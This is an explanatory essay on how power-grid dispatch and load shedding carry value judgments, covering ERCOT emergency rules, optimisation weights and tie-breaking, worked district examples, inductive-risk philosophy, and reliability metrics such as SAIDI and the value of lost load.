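# Value judgments in power-grid dispatch and load shedding, and what happens to them when AI takes control

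## How a power grid decides who loses electricity

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of customers from an electricity grid. Operators use it when power runs short, to keep supply and demand in balance and avoid a wider collapse. It comes at the end of a chain that starts with dispatch, the repeated decision about how much each power plant, battery or flexible load should produce or use ("load" is the engineers' word for demand). The chain determines which homes and businesses go without electricity and for how long, though grid companies tend to present all of it as engineering. It now matters in practice how much of that outcome follows from physics and how much from somebody's view of whose loss matters more, because data centres are adding very large new loads and researchers are training software to make some of the decisions.

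### Why supply and demand must match

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators or batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that sets reliability standards for North America, treats each separate grid as one large machine in which all the generators turn in step. The machine's speed is the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and drops when demand exceeds supply.

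When a large power plant fails, the heavy rotors of the remaining generators supply the missing energy for the first few seconds, an effect engineers call inertia. This slows the rotors and lowers the grid's frequency. Electric motors across the grid slow too, and draw a little less power. Over roughly the next minute, governors, which work like cruise control in a car, stop the frequency from falling further by raising the output of plants with spare capacity. Automatic signals from a control centre bring the frequency back to 60 Hz over the following minutes, and operators rebuild their reserves over the hours after that. Grids lose generators every day, and customers rarely notice.

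When the reserves are too small to cover the loss, the grid's frequency stays too low, and power plants cannot run safely for long at the wrong speed. In Texas, which has its own grid, *System Operations and Control Requirements* (2022), from the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), allows most plants to disconnect after nine minutes at 59.4 Hz or below. At 58.4 Hz the minimum falls to 30 seconds, and at 57.5 Hz a plant may disconnect immediately. Each disconnection worsens the shortage for the remaining plants, which can lead more of them to disconnect until the entire grid blacks out. Restoring the grid takes hours or days. Load shedding stops this process by deliberately reducing demand.

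### From routine dispatch to emergency measures

On an ordinary day, grid operators don't ration electricity. In much of the United States, plant owners offer electricity at a price, and the grid operator picks the cheapest mix that will meet the next day's forecast demand, then adjusts it every few minutes as conditions change. FERC's *Energy Markets*, a guide from the federal energy regulator, describes this as selecting resources from lowest cost to highest. In Texas, the dispatch software runs every five minutes, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2026). It uses the sellers' offers and the limits of the transmission lines and each plant. Between runs, a separate program corrects the grid's frequency every four seconds.

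As spare capacity shrinks, the operator moves to emergency measures. The operating manual that ERCOT (2026) put into force on 1 September bases the thresholds for these measures on grid frequency and the amount of reserve capacity that can respond quickly.

| Stage | Main trigger | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before an alert | Operators expect a shortage | Public appeals to save power; extra plants; paid cuts in use by customers under contract |
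| Level 1 | Reserve below 2,500 MW | Remaining reserve plants; emergency imports from neighbouring grids |
| Level 2 | Reserve below 2,000 MW, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Lower voltage on local lines; disconnection of customers who sold their readiness to be cut |
| Level 3 | Reserve stuck below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 Hz | Load shedding of customers who made no such deal |

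Up to Level 2, most of the people who give up electricity have volunteered or been paid to do so. Level 3 extends the cuts to customers who never agreed to an interruption, which the industry calls firm load. When supply recovers, operators must restore all firm load before they let the paid volunteers resume normal use.

The September revision added a step at Level 2, in which operators instruct certain users to cut their consumption or switch to back-up generation. These users have arrangements with a generator and a duty to curtail from the state's utility commission. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported a related federal measure from October, an emergency order that authorised a distributor to direct "large-load customers" to back-up power if needed. The steps, and users' places in them, can therefore change within a few months.

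### Automatic and manual shedding

Some shortages develop too fast for operators to order cuts by telephone. For these, utilities install relays that automatically disconnect a line when the grid's frequency falls below a set value. This is called underfrequency load shedding (UFLS). In Texas, at least 25 per cent of the load must be connected through such relays. The first stage acts at 59.3 Hz and removes at least 5 per cent of the load; the total must reach at least 15 per cent by 58.9 Hz and 25 per cent by 58.5 Hz. Each relay must trip within 30 cycles, or half a second. ERCOT has adopted a smoother schedule that sheds 5 per cent of the load at each of five stages. It will take effect once ERCOT's systems are ready, but no earlier than 1 October 2026.

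Engineers selected the customers before that half second began, when they decided which lines would carry relays and at what setting. ERCOT requires utilities to spread the relays geographically as much as possible, so that no one area takes too much of the cut, and to ignore which company sells the customer electricity. After a relay has acted, the utility may reconnect those customers and disconnect others instead, provided the total cut stays the same until ERCOT approves a reduction.

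Relays that shed load automatically do not always prevent a blackout. On 28 April 2025, the frequency in Spain and Portugal fell to 48 Hz and automatic shedding began to disconnect consumers, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain*. Both countries' mainland grids still went dark. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from the European association of transmission operators, attributes the collapse to several interacting faults, including a rapid rise in voltage that disconnected one generator after another. Shedding corrects a shortage of supply, but the failure did not begin with a shortage.

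Manual load shedding is slower and starts with an order. Under ERCOT's operating guide (2026), the operator at Level 3 directs the state's transmission operators to disconnect firm load in blocks of 100 MW. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2007* (2025) gives the operator on shift authority to shed firm load without a superior's approval.

Which kind of shedding comes first depends on how fast the shortage develops. If several plants fail together, the frequency can drop through 59.3 Hz before anyone can give an order, and the relays act first. In a slow shortage the manual order comes first, because its triggers of 59.91 and 59.8 Hz are deliberately set above the first relay stage. Voice of Denton's *ERCOT Updates Emergency Reserve Requirements*, a local news report, describes a review of three and a half years of inertia data in which ERCOT found that it needed 1,500 MW of reserve to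 keep the relays from acting. Operators will therefore disconnect some customers while the grid still has capacity in reserve, accepting a limited outage to make a larger and less orderly one less likely.

### Circuits and rotation

The grid operator decides how much demand to cut, and local companies choose which customers to disconnect. ERCOT divides each order among transmission operators according to their share of demand during the system's peak quarter-hour, using separate tables for summer and winter. An operator with 4 per cent of that peak would have to cut 40 MW of a 1,000 MW order. The shares come from an earlier season and stay fixed throughout an event, even if an operator's customers are using less than usual.

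To meet its share, a utility switches off circuits, or feeders, which are local power lines that each serve a group of customers. A circuit is usually the smallest unit a utility can switch off remotely. Some utilities cannot be that selective. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), notes that many MRO members have to shed load higher up, on transmission or sub-transmission lines.

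The size of the unit being disconnected affects who can be spared. *Load shedding*, a notice from the Australian utility Powercor, tells customers that the company is unlikely to be able to keep power on for individual homes, including those with life-support equipment. A major hospital may keep its power because it has its own feeder. Austin Energy's *Important Information About Electricity Load Shedding* says that the Texas utility keeps a register of medically vulnerable residents, but that registration does not exempt them from load shedding.

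Utilities then rotate the outages from one group of circuits to another so that no group stays dark for long. At Powercor, each outage typically lasts one to two hours. In February 2021, the utility in Lincoln, Nebraska, shortened its outages from two hours to one because of the cold, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding*. But rotation requires spare circuits to switch off next. Austin Energy warns that if the order to cut load is large enough, a utility may be unable to rotate outages without risking the stability of the grid, and some customers will lose power for an extended period, as happened in the Texas blackouts of 2021.

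Utilities decide in advance which circuits to protect. Lincoln sorts its critical customers into two tiers by how much an outage would harm public welfare and safety, and its written policy describes each placement as a "best judgment" estimate. The types of customer it considers include hospitals, water pumps, fire stations, prisons and the State Capitol. Powercor states that the first areas to lose power will be mainly residential. In Texas, ERCOT tells utilities to keep circuits with critical customers and circuits with relays off the list for manual cuts as far as they can. Most manual cuts fall on the remaining circuits.

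### The parts of an optimisation

Much of this chain already runs on optimisation software, or could. Such software searches for the best available option within stated limits. For example, a grid might have to meet 100 MW of demand from two plants. Plant A can produce up to 80 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 50 MW at $50.

The decision variables are the quantities the software can set, here the outputs of the two plants, *a* and *b*. The constraints are the conditions any answer must satisfy, here that *a* + *b* = 100, *a* is at most 80 and *b* is at most 50. The objective function is the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the hourly cost, 20*a* + 50*b*. The software runs A at its full 80 MW and takes the other 20 MW from B, for $2,600 an hour.

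Now let demand rise to 150 MW. The plants can supply only 130, so no values of *a* and *b* satisfy the constraints. To get an answer at all, the engineer has to add new decision variables, the power *s* cut from each circuit, and the balance becomes:

*a* + *b* + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … = 150

The cuts also need a place in the objective function, or the software would treat disconnection as free and shed far more than necessary. The usual method is to add a penalty for each one:

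*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Each *w* is a weight that sets how much one customer's or place's loss counts. A circuit with a higher weight keeps its power longer. If all the weights are equal, every way of dividing the missing 20 MW scores the same, so something outside the objective, such as the order of the circuits in a file, has to break the tie.

Demand, plant capacity and the heat a line can bear are facts about the world that an engineer can measure, though the measurements can be wrong. The objective and the weights are preferences, and no measurement can show whether cost is the right thing to minimise or whether one circuit should count double. Federal law combines facts and preferences in the U.S. Code's *Study on the benefits of economic dispatch*, which defines economic dispatch as running plants "at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the operational limits of the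 equipment. Lowest cost is an objective and the limits are constraints, but "reliably" is harder to classify because it depends partly on how equipment behaves and partly on how much risk of a shortage people will accept.

Value judgments and physical limits can take the same form. A programmer can enter "never disconnect circuit 7" as a constraint, beside the capacity of a transformer. Exceeding that capacity would overheat the transformer, whereas circuit 7 is exempt because somebody decided that the hospital on it should come first.

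### Value judgments and distributional choices

A value judgment here is a judgment, which measurement alone cannot settle, that one outcome is better than another or that one loss matters more. A distributional choice is a choice that affects who bears a burden or receives a benefit. For example, suppose a school bus has to collect children from scattered villages. The driving times are facts, but whether to minimize the total journey or the ride of the child who lives farthest away is a value judgment. The resulting route is a distributional choice because it determines which children have to get up earliest.

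A choice can burden some people more than others even if no one intends it to. A planner who collected children in alphabetical order would still send some of them to the bus stop earlier than others.

The Texas rules alone divide burdens in several ways. The market software selects plants by price. The four-second frequency program divides its corrections proportionally among the plants that sell this service, regardless of price. ERCOT allocates orders to shed firm load by share of peak demand. At Level 2, it can call on a random sample of the paid volunteers or on all of them at once.

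A fixed rule, an optimiser or a learned controller can carry out such choices. A fixed rule specifies the action for each condition in advance, as when a relay is set to open at 59.3 Hz. An optimiser calculates the action each time by searching for the best score on an objective that people have written. A learned controller follows a decision rule that no engineer wrote. During training on data or simulation, an algorithm adjusts that rule to earn a higher score from a reward function.

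## Is dispatch a neutral calculation? The claim and a worked test

Grid companies can make a serious case that the calculation behind dispatch and load shedding is neutral. Physical limits determine which plans a grid can carry out. The software looks for the least wasteful of these, and waste helps nobody. Legislatures and regulators have already chosen any values in the process, such as protecting hospitals, and the operator only applies them.

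A solver, the program that searches for the best plan, knows only the numbers an engineer enters about the people on a circuit, so it cannot show personal favouritism. It can reject a plan that cuts more power than necessary without any judgment about who deserves electricity. An operator who changed the answer to suit a private sense of justice would be using a power that voters never granted. Federal law sets lowest cost as the aim of dispatch, so an engineer who minimises cost can fairly claim to be following instructions.

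Everyday practice mostly fits this description. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) describes current methods as concerned mainly with the physical performance of the network. The traditional criteria it lists are stability, frequency, voltage, power losses and the importance of the load, and engineers can measure all but the last.

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) reject the general form of the claim, arguing that optimisation is "not ethically neutral simply because it is quantitative and scientific". They find value judgments in the objective, the constraints, the choice of decision variables and the shortcuts that make a problem solvable. We can check whether they are right about power grids by writing down the dispatch problem.

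### Where the weights enter

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, set out the minimum load-shedding problem for a damaged grid, and remark that operators routinely use some variant of it. If *sᵢ* is the power cut at place *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *Dᵢ* is its demand, the problem is to minimise

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

subject to these constraints:

- Power balance: total generation = total demand − total cuts.
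- Plant limits: each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- Cut limits: 0 ≤ *sᵢ* ≤ *Dᵢ*.
- Line limits: −*F* ≤ *b*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) ≤ *F* for every line.

In the line limits, *F* is the most power the line can carry without overheating, and *b* describes how readily it conducts. The angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ describe the timing of the alternating voltage at the line's two ends. The flow of power depends on the difference between these angles, so an operator cannot send power down whichever line has room.

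Physics determines the constraints but not the weights. Sundar and colleagues also give an unweighted version, in which every *w* equals 1. Setting the weights equal is still a value judgment, because it makes a megawatt at a dialysis clinic count exactly as much as a megawatt at a car wash. It also values load by power rather than by the number of people served, so a house drawing ten kilowatts has ten times the claim of a flat drawing one.

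Sundar and colleagues tested the effect of weights on a standard test network with ten loads, damaging five lines at a time in 9,765 different combinations. Doubling the weight on two of the loads reduced their average share of the total cut from about 16 per cent to about 10 per cent and moved the outages to loads with lower weights.

Equal weights can also produce very unequal outages. Fang and colleagues put the same penalty, $500,000 per megawatt-hour, on cuts at every bus (a junction in the network model). They removed the largest generator, leaving 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. When they set no effective limit on inequality, the solver cut power at only three buses, one of which lost nearly all its power. Spreading the cuts almost evenly raised the total cost by 1.27 per cent and the total cut by about 1 MW.

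The three buses lost out because of network limits and line losses. Long lines waste some energy as heat, so cutting the customers at the far end saves both the power they use and the power lost on the way. Fang and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to minimise losses therefore tend to cut remote places first. People who live far from a power plant have a reason to object to the instruction "avoid waste", even though it sounds uncontroversial.

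### Three districts and a 30 MW shortage

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. Three districts need a total of 130 MW, but the grid can supply only 100 MW. There are no line limits, and operators can cut any amount in any district. Each district's load is divided evenly among its meters (customer connections).

| District | Demand | Meters | Loss per MWh cut |
|---|---|---|---|
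| A | 60 MW | 100 | $20,000 |
| B | 40 MW | 20,000 | $6,000 |
| C | 30 MW | 30,000 | $3,000 |

A could be factories, B a mix of shops and homes, and C homes. The last column is the value of lost load (VOLL), an estimate, in money, of the harm from each unit of electricity not supplied. Here is what four simple rules would do.

| Rule | Cut from A, B and C | Money lost per hour | Meters affected |
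|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest megawatts cut | Any split adding up to 30 MW | $90,000 to $600,000 | 50 to 30,000 |
| Least money lost | 0, 0 and 30 MW | $90,000 | 30,000 |
| Fewest meters cut | 30, 0 and 0 MW | $600,000 | 50 |
| Equal percentages | 13.8, 9.2 and 6.9 MW | About $353,000 | About 11,560 |

Minimising the money lost blacks out the whole of C, while minimising the number of meters cut off takes half the power from A and cuts off no homes. Both rules use the same formula and differ only in their weights per megawatt, which for A, B and C are 20,000, 6,000 and 3,000 for money, and about 1.7, 500 and 1,000 for meters. The two sets of weights rank the districts in opposite order, and nothing about the generators or the wires is a reason to choose one set over the other.

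Combining the rules doesn't avoid the judgment. Suppose an analyst adds to the money loss a charge of *h* dollars for every meter without power for an hour, to cover hardship that the estimates miss. Taking all 30 MW from one district then costs:

- A: 600,000 + 50*h*
- B: 180,000 + 15,000*h*
- C: 90,000 + 30,000*h*

If *h* is below $6, district C loses power. If it is between $6 and about $28, B does, and above that, A does. A disagreement of a few dollars over how to value a household's hour without power can therefore move the entire blackout from one district to another. Meter readings can't determine *h*, though surveys might inform the choice.

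### How software breaks a tie

The rule that minimises megawatts has equal weights, so every split of the 30 MW gets the same score, even though the rule looks the most technical of the four. *The Optimal Power Flow Operator* (2019) explains that such ties arise in linear problems when the objective is perpendicular to a face of the region of allowed plans. An operator can shift cuts between districts along that face without changing the score.

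The software returns a single plan even when several tie for the lowest cost. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* on a three-bus network, where the commercial solver Gurobi gave all 100 units of output to one generator although other ways of dividing it would have cost the same. They note that the number of tied solutions can grow exponentially in realistic networks, and that Gurobi's plan would fail under a fuller model of the physics that includes line losses. The simplification that made the problem easy to solve therefore also affected the answer.

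An arbitrary choice need not be random. A solver that processes the same file in the same way may pick the same district in every shortage, and the residents would have no way of knowing that the order of a list was the reason.

A lottery would at least be transparent, but somebody has to decide how to allocate the tickets. If each district gets one ticket, A has a one-in-three chance of taking the cut. If each meter gets a ticket and the drawn meter's district takes the cut, the chance is 0.2 per cent for A and about 60 per cent for C.

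Viens and colleagues suggest listing the tied and nearly tied solutions and having a regulatory committee rank them on some further concern, such as pollution or market fairness. In one of their toy problems, accepting a main score 1 per cent below the best raises a secondary score from 1 to 100. Accountable people would then make the remaining choice, provided someone has the software produce the list.

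*Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) treats each load as either on or off, as it would be with a real switch. An exact match to the shortfall may then be impossible, so its method selects the smallest set of loads that covers it. If a single switch controlled each invented district, this rule would black out C every time, because C's demand is exactly 30 MW, while cutting B would overshoot by 10 MW and cutting A by 30 MW. The rule would break the tie, and C's 30,000 meters would lose power because of the size of their district.

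### When the wires leave only one answer

Now suppose that the only line into C fails and C has no power plant of its own. The remaining plants can still produce 100 MW, exactly what A and B use. C loses its 30 MW whatever weights the engineer enters, because switching off a factory in A cannot move power into C. The equal-percentage rule can no longer be followed, and the other three rules all give the same answer, so the neutrality claim is correct for this operating decision.

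If the line is less badly damaged and can still carry 10 MW, C has to lose at least 20 MW, but the operator can take the other 10 MW from any of the three districts.

Sundar and colleagues tested 9,765 damage combinations on one small network, which gives some idea of how often physical limits alone determine who loses power. They used a fairness scale from 0, where one load takes the whole cut, to 1, where every load takes an equal cut. Full equality was physically possible in only 634 cases. A plan scoring at least 0.5 was possible in every case, though in the most extreme one they report it meant cutting about 2.4 times as much power as the minimum. These proportions may not hold for other networks. An operator who says that perfect equality was impossible will often be telling the truth, but on this network the constraints narrowed the choice without removing it.

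The limits an operator faces today may also come from someone's earlier choice. *AC-OPF Feasibility Analysis and Sensitivity-Guided Capacitor Placement in a High-PV Islanded Microgrid* (2026) simulates 47 hours on a small, self-contained grid with a lot of solar power. With the existing equipment, the software left 16.07 MW of the total 87.81 MW of demand unserved to relieve voltage stress. With added capacitors, which support voltage, it served all of the demand.

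The operator on shift has to take missing capacitors as a given, but the company that decides where to install them is making a spending decision. Laufer and colleagues warn about dividing problems in this way, so that the result of one decision becomes a fixed input to another and nobody examines the two together. If C has only one line, somebody may have judged that a second was not worth the money.

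### Values that lawmakers set in advance

The remaining defence of neutrality, that elected bodies and regulators have already settled the value questions, is only partly true. Rules made in advance often work as constraints, which can leave a great deal open. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) compares norms to constraints, which a plan either meets or breaks, and values to objectives, which rank plans as better or worse.

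Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted plan over another. A law protecting a hospital in B would still let the operator black out C in every shortage. They add that optimal plans tend to only just satisfy a constraint. If a developer has to include some rent-stabilised flats and wants to maximise profit, the "optimal" building may contain the minimum number. Similarly, if a utility faced a two-hour limit on outages and its software penalised every switching operation, the software would tend to leave each circuit dark for the full two hours.

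The Texas rules leave many such gaps, since utility staff still choose which unprotected circuits to cut. Legislators also didn't make the "best judgment" placements on Lincoln's list of critical customers, though they may have been content to let engineers make them.

Even a complete set of instructions would not make the calculation neutral between A and C. If a legislature fixed every weight, the operator would faithfully carry out its decision, and the software would favour whoever the legislature had decided to favour. That could be entirely proper, because the legislature has the authority to choose. Calling the result "optimal" adds nothing to that justification. Laufer and colleagues observe that replacing "minimise" with "maximise" in the same problem yields another optimal solution with the opposite effect.

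### Errors with unequal costs

So far the operator has known the size of the shortage, but real operators work from forecasts. Values enter into forecasting too, according to an argument that the philosopher of science Richard Rudner made in 1953 and that Jeffrey (1956) quotes at length in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. With equally good test results, one might accept a batch of ball bearings for roller skates but reject a batch of polio vaccine.

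Grid operators face the same problem when they shed load while some capacity remains in reserve. Suppose the three invented districts all have power, but only because the grid is using its last 30 MW of reserve. If another plant fails, all three districts lose power for ten hours, at a cost of $15.3 million. Cutting 30 MW of load for an hour restores the reserve and prevents that blackout.

If the operator would take the 30 MW from C, the cut costs $90,000 and is worthwhile, judged by expected money loss, once the chance of a failure exceeds about 0.6 per cent. If the operator would take it from A, the cut costs $600,000 and the threshold rises to about 3.9 per cent. How much evidence the operator needs before acting therefore depends on the weights. With a 2 per cent chance of failure, the operator should act if C will bear the cost and wait if A will.

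Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from a study's final conclusion to the work that leads up to it. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven pathologists resorted to majority voting. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which exposes the public to harm. One who calls them all cancerous will tend to make it look more dangerous than it is, which burdens industry with unnecessary rules. Douglas argues that when the evidence doesn't settle the question, a responsible scientist has to weigh those consequences.

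She also notes that scientists seldom choose their threshold for statistical significance deliberately. They usually take it from the custom of their field or from a software package. Similarly, when solutions tie on a grid, a program's default can determine which one is used without anyone realising there was a choice.

Douglas's argument is about which way to lean when honest forecasts could be wrong in either direction. She denies that values can count as evidence for what is true, so her argument doesn't justify inflating expected demand out of dislike for data centres.

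### Can experts advise without taking sides?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Whether a batch of vaccine is "safe enough" has no single answer, because a doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to monkeys. A scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

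Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 2 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, but he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

Gregor Betz offered a broader version of the reply in 2013. Ward and Creel explain in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* that Betz thinks scientists can hedge their claims until no serious doubt remains. They can give a range, say something is possible, or state an assumption and report what follows from it. A sufficiently hedged claim would be as safe as "Coal burns", so no one would need to weigh the consequences of its being wrong, and elected officials would supply the values.

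Ward and Creel doubt that such claims would be much use. A prediction that average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is very safe, but nobody could plan around it. Likewise, a grid forecaster could be almost certain that tomorrow's peak demand will be between half and double today's. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also concludes that, for pragmatic reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgments. According to Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, though the question is not completely settled. Stamenkovic's *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’* (2023) defends the more modest aim of minimising, rather than eliminating, the influence of values on whether scientists accept a claim.

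*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) gives the most practical form of the reply for grid planning. It proposes that advisers state social goals as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. The table of four rules is advice of this kind, since it shows what each rule would do to the three districts and leaves the choice to the reader. The table is still not perfectly neutral, because somebody decided to count meters and not, say, residents who depend on medical equipment. But a regulator who notices the omission can ask for another row.

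### When a machine has to act

A controller must choose the cuts itself because it cannot hand over a table of options and wait for a decision. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) describes a learned method that identifies which limits will bind for a given pattern of demand, then finds the cuts by solving a set of linear equations, which is faster than running the full optimisation. In a small worked example, it cuts 0.1 units at each of three buses, the same answer as the optimiser. The researchers had set a penalty of 1,000 so that the system would prefer generation to shedding, and a rule that no bus could take more than half the total cut. An operator could not infer either choice from the three numbers alone.

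Betz's defence does not apply to a controller. A forecaster can express uncertainty by saying that a shortage is 70 per cent likely, but a controller must either switch off a circuit or leave it on. It can spread a cut over several districts, but doing so already decides who should lose power. The value-free ideal was also never meant to cover actions such as disconnecting a neighbourhood. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, restricts it to "genuinely scientific choices".

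Jeffrey's position is easier to defend, but it no longer supports the claim that dispatch is neutral. He kept values out of the scientist's work by assigning them to whoever chooses a definite action. His example was a skater deciding whether to trust the ice, who cannot arrange to fall in only part way. On a grid, forecasting demand can still count as the scientist's work, but opening a switch is a definite action, so a system that does both needs a source for the weights it gives to different outcomes.

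Carrier's menu of options is still useful if people see it before a shortage. A utility can show its regulator what different weights would do in a range of likely shortages, including how the software would break ties, and then program the controller with the regulator's choice. They have to settle this in advance because an underfrequency relay has to trip within half a second, which leaves no time for a hearing. Any question the regulator leaves open will be decided by the engineer who enters the weights, or by the order in which a file lists the circuits.

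## Reliability targets and the price put on lost power

Regulators already publish numbers for how much lost power matters, and a utility that needs weights for its software is likely to start from them. Some are targets or averages for how often and how long customers go without electricity. Another is the value of lost load (VOLL), the price per megawatt-hour (MWh) used earlier to compare losses in the three invented districts. These numbers are partly measurements, but someone also had to decide whose outages to count and what an hour without power is worth to people with very different incomes.

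### Four averages

Planners test a future grid by simulating the same year many times, with different weather and different plant failures. In each simulated year they record the hours in which supply fell short and the energy that customers went without. ACER's *Decision 06 2026 ERAA 2025 Annex Id Detailed rules* (2026), from the European Union's agency for energy regulators, defines the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) as the average of those hours and the expected energy not served (EENS) as the average of that energy. If *H* is the hours of shortage in a simulated year, *E* is the unserved energy and *N* is the number of simulated years, then

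LOLE = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ) ÷ *N*

EENS = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Both are forecasts, and both concern shortages of supply. To track outages that have already happened, from any cause, utilities use SAIDI, short for system average interruption duration index, and SAIFI, in which "frequency" replaces "duration":

SAIDI = total minutes without power, added up over all customers ÷ number of customers served

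SAIFI = total interruptions, added up over all customers ÷ number of customers served

| Measure | What it adds up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LOLE | Hours or days with any shortage | How deep the shortage was; who lost power |
| EENS | Megawatt-hours not supplied | Whether the loss came all at once; who lost power |
| SAIDI | Minutes without power | Whether many people shared them or a few had them all |
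| SAIFI | Interruptions | How long they lasted; whether they hit the same people |

A shortage of 10 MW for three hours adds as much to loss of load expectation (LOLE) as a shortage of 10,000 MW for three hours. Expected energy not served (EENS) distinguishes the two, at 30 MWh and 30,000 MWh, but the same 30,000 MWh could be lost in one severe outage or over a hundred minor ones.

Averaging over simulated years can also hide rare but severe shortages. Suppose 97 of 100 simulated years have no shortage and the other three have 100 hours each. The LOLE is then 3 hours a year, which sounds mild. ACER also reports the median and the 95th percentile of the simulated years, but in this example both are zero.

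North American planners usually count the days on which a shortage occurs. *Power system reliability*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, gives the common limit as 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. A ten-minute shortage therefore counts as much toward the limit as a twenty-hour one.

SAIDI also doesn't show how outage time is distributed among customers. Suppose each of a utility's 1,000 customers loses power once in a year, for two hours. The next year, 20 customers lose power once, for 100 hours each, and the other 980 never do. Both years contain 2,000 customer-hours of outage, so SAIDI is two hours in both. SAIFI falls from 1 to 0.02, which makes the second year look fifty times better. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average length of an interruption, which rises from 2 hours to 100, but even that doesn't show whether the same customers have long outages year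 after year.

Sharing out a shortage can even make a utility's SAIFI worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers have to be off at any moment during a ten-hour shortage. SAIDI is one hour however the utility distributes the outage. But SAIFI is 0.1 if the same 100 customers stay off throughout, and 1 if the utility moves the outage to a new group every hour so that everyone loses one hour.

None of the four measures accounts for how much each customer needs electricity. SAIDI gives a flat where someone uses a ventilator the same weight as an empty holiday house, because each has one meter. EENS, like weighting every megawatt equally, gives more weight to whichever home uses more electricity.

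The European average also depends on how analysts combine the national figures. ACER's *Security of EU electricity supply* (2025) puts average SAIDI in the EU for 2021 to 2024 at 1 hour 45 minutes, or 1 hour 23 minutes when countries are weighted by population. Spain does not report SAIDI, so unless that changes, the European average will omit most of the people who lost power in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. ACER also found that inadequate supply caused none of the outages it reviewed. A country can therefore comfortably meet its LOLE target while its customers lose power because of fallen lines.

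### Days that drop out of the total

One hurricane can add more outage minutes to these averages than several ordinary years do. That makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether a utility is trimming its trees and replacing old equipment, so IEEE Standard 1366 lets utilities set aside "major event days".

To find them, an analyst takes five years of daily SAIDI figures and converts each to its natural logarithm. If *α* is the mean of the logarithms and *β* is their standard deviation, the threshold is

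*T* = e^(*α* + 2.5*β*)

Any day with a SAIDI above *T* is counted separately. For example, if a typical day has a SAIDI of 0.2 minutes and *β* is 1.2, the threshold is about 4 minutes. If a utility with a million customers left 10,000 of them without power for a whole day, that would add 14.4 minutes to SAIDI, and the day would be excluded from the headline figure.

Excluding those days makes sense for judging how well the utility maintains its lines, but much less sense for judging what customers went through, because those days hurt them most. In *The Value of Electricity Reliability* (2023), Brown and Muehlenbachs describe how the Californian utility PG&E began switching off lines in dangerous weather to stop them from starting wildfires. Its average SAIDI rose from 179 minutes in 2013 to 2017 to 828 minutes in 2018 and 2019. A total without the shut-off days would miss much of that rise.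 Even the full figure is less than 14 hours per customer, whereas the cut that began on 26 October 2019 left about 770,000 homes without power for 70 hours on average, and some for nearly six days.

### The customer who does not exist

In *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage*, Hanser (2026) objects to reporting a single EENS figure for a whole system. Such a figure counts all unserved energy as equally valuable, so the reliability it describes "belongs to a representative customer who does not exist". Hanser would replace it with a schedule of expected unserved energy for each class of customer, grouped by how much they value their supply.

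Others have tried to keep a single number but make it reflect how outages are distributed among customers. *Fairness and inequality in power system reliability* (2019), by Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues, proposes indices based on the variance of reliability between customers and on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same reliability and approaches 1 if a few people bear all the outages. A regulator could track such an index each year alongside SAIDI. It would distinguish the two years in the example above, but it would not show whether the 20 unlucky customers were factories or nursing homes, so a regulator could reasonably ask for Hanser's schedule as well.

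### Estimating the value of lost load

Customers can't normally buy an hour without a power cut, so VOLL has no market price and economists have to estimate it, most often by asking people. *Investigation of Residential Value of Lost Load* (Matsubara, Mae and Matsuhashi, 2025) surveyed 2,131 people in two regions of Japan about an imaginary two-hour outage on a summer afternoon. Respondents were asked whether they would pay a given fee to avoid it, and a second question raised or lowered the fee depending on the first answer. Dividing the median amount they would pay by typical consumption gave a VOLL of about 501 yen per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for an outage announced the day before and 560 yen for a sudden one.

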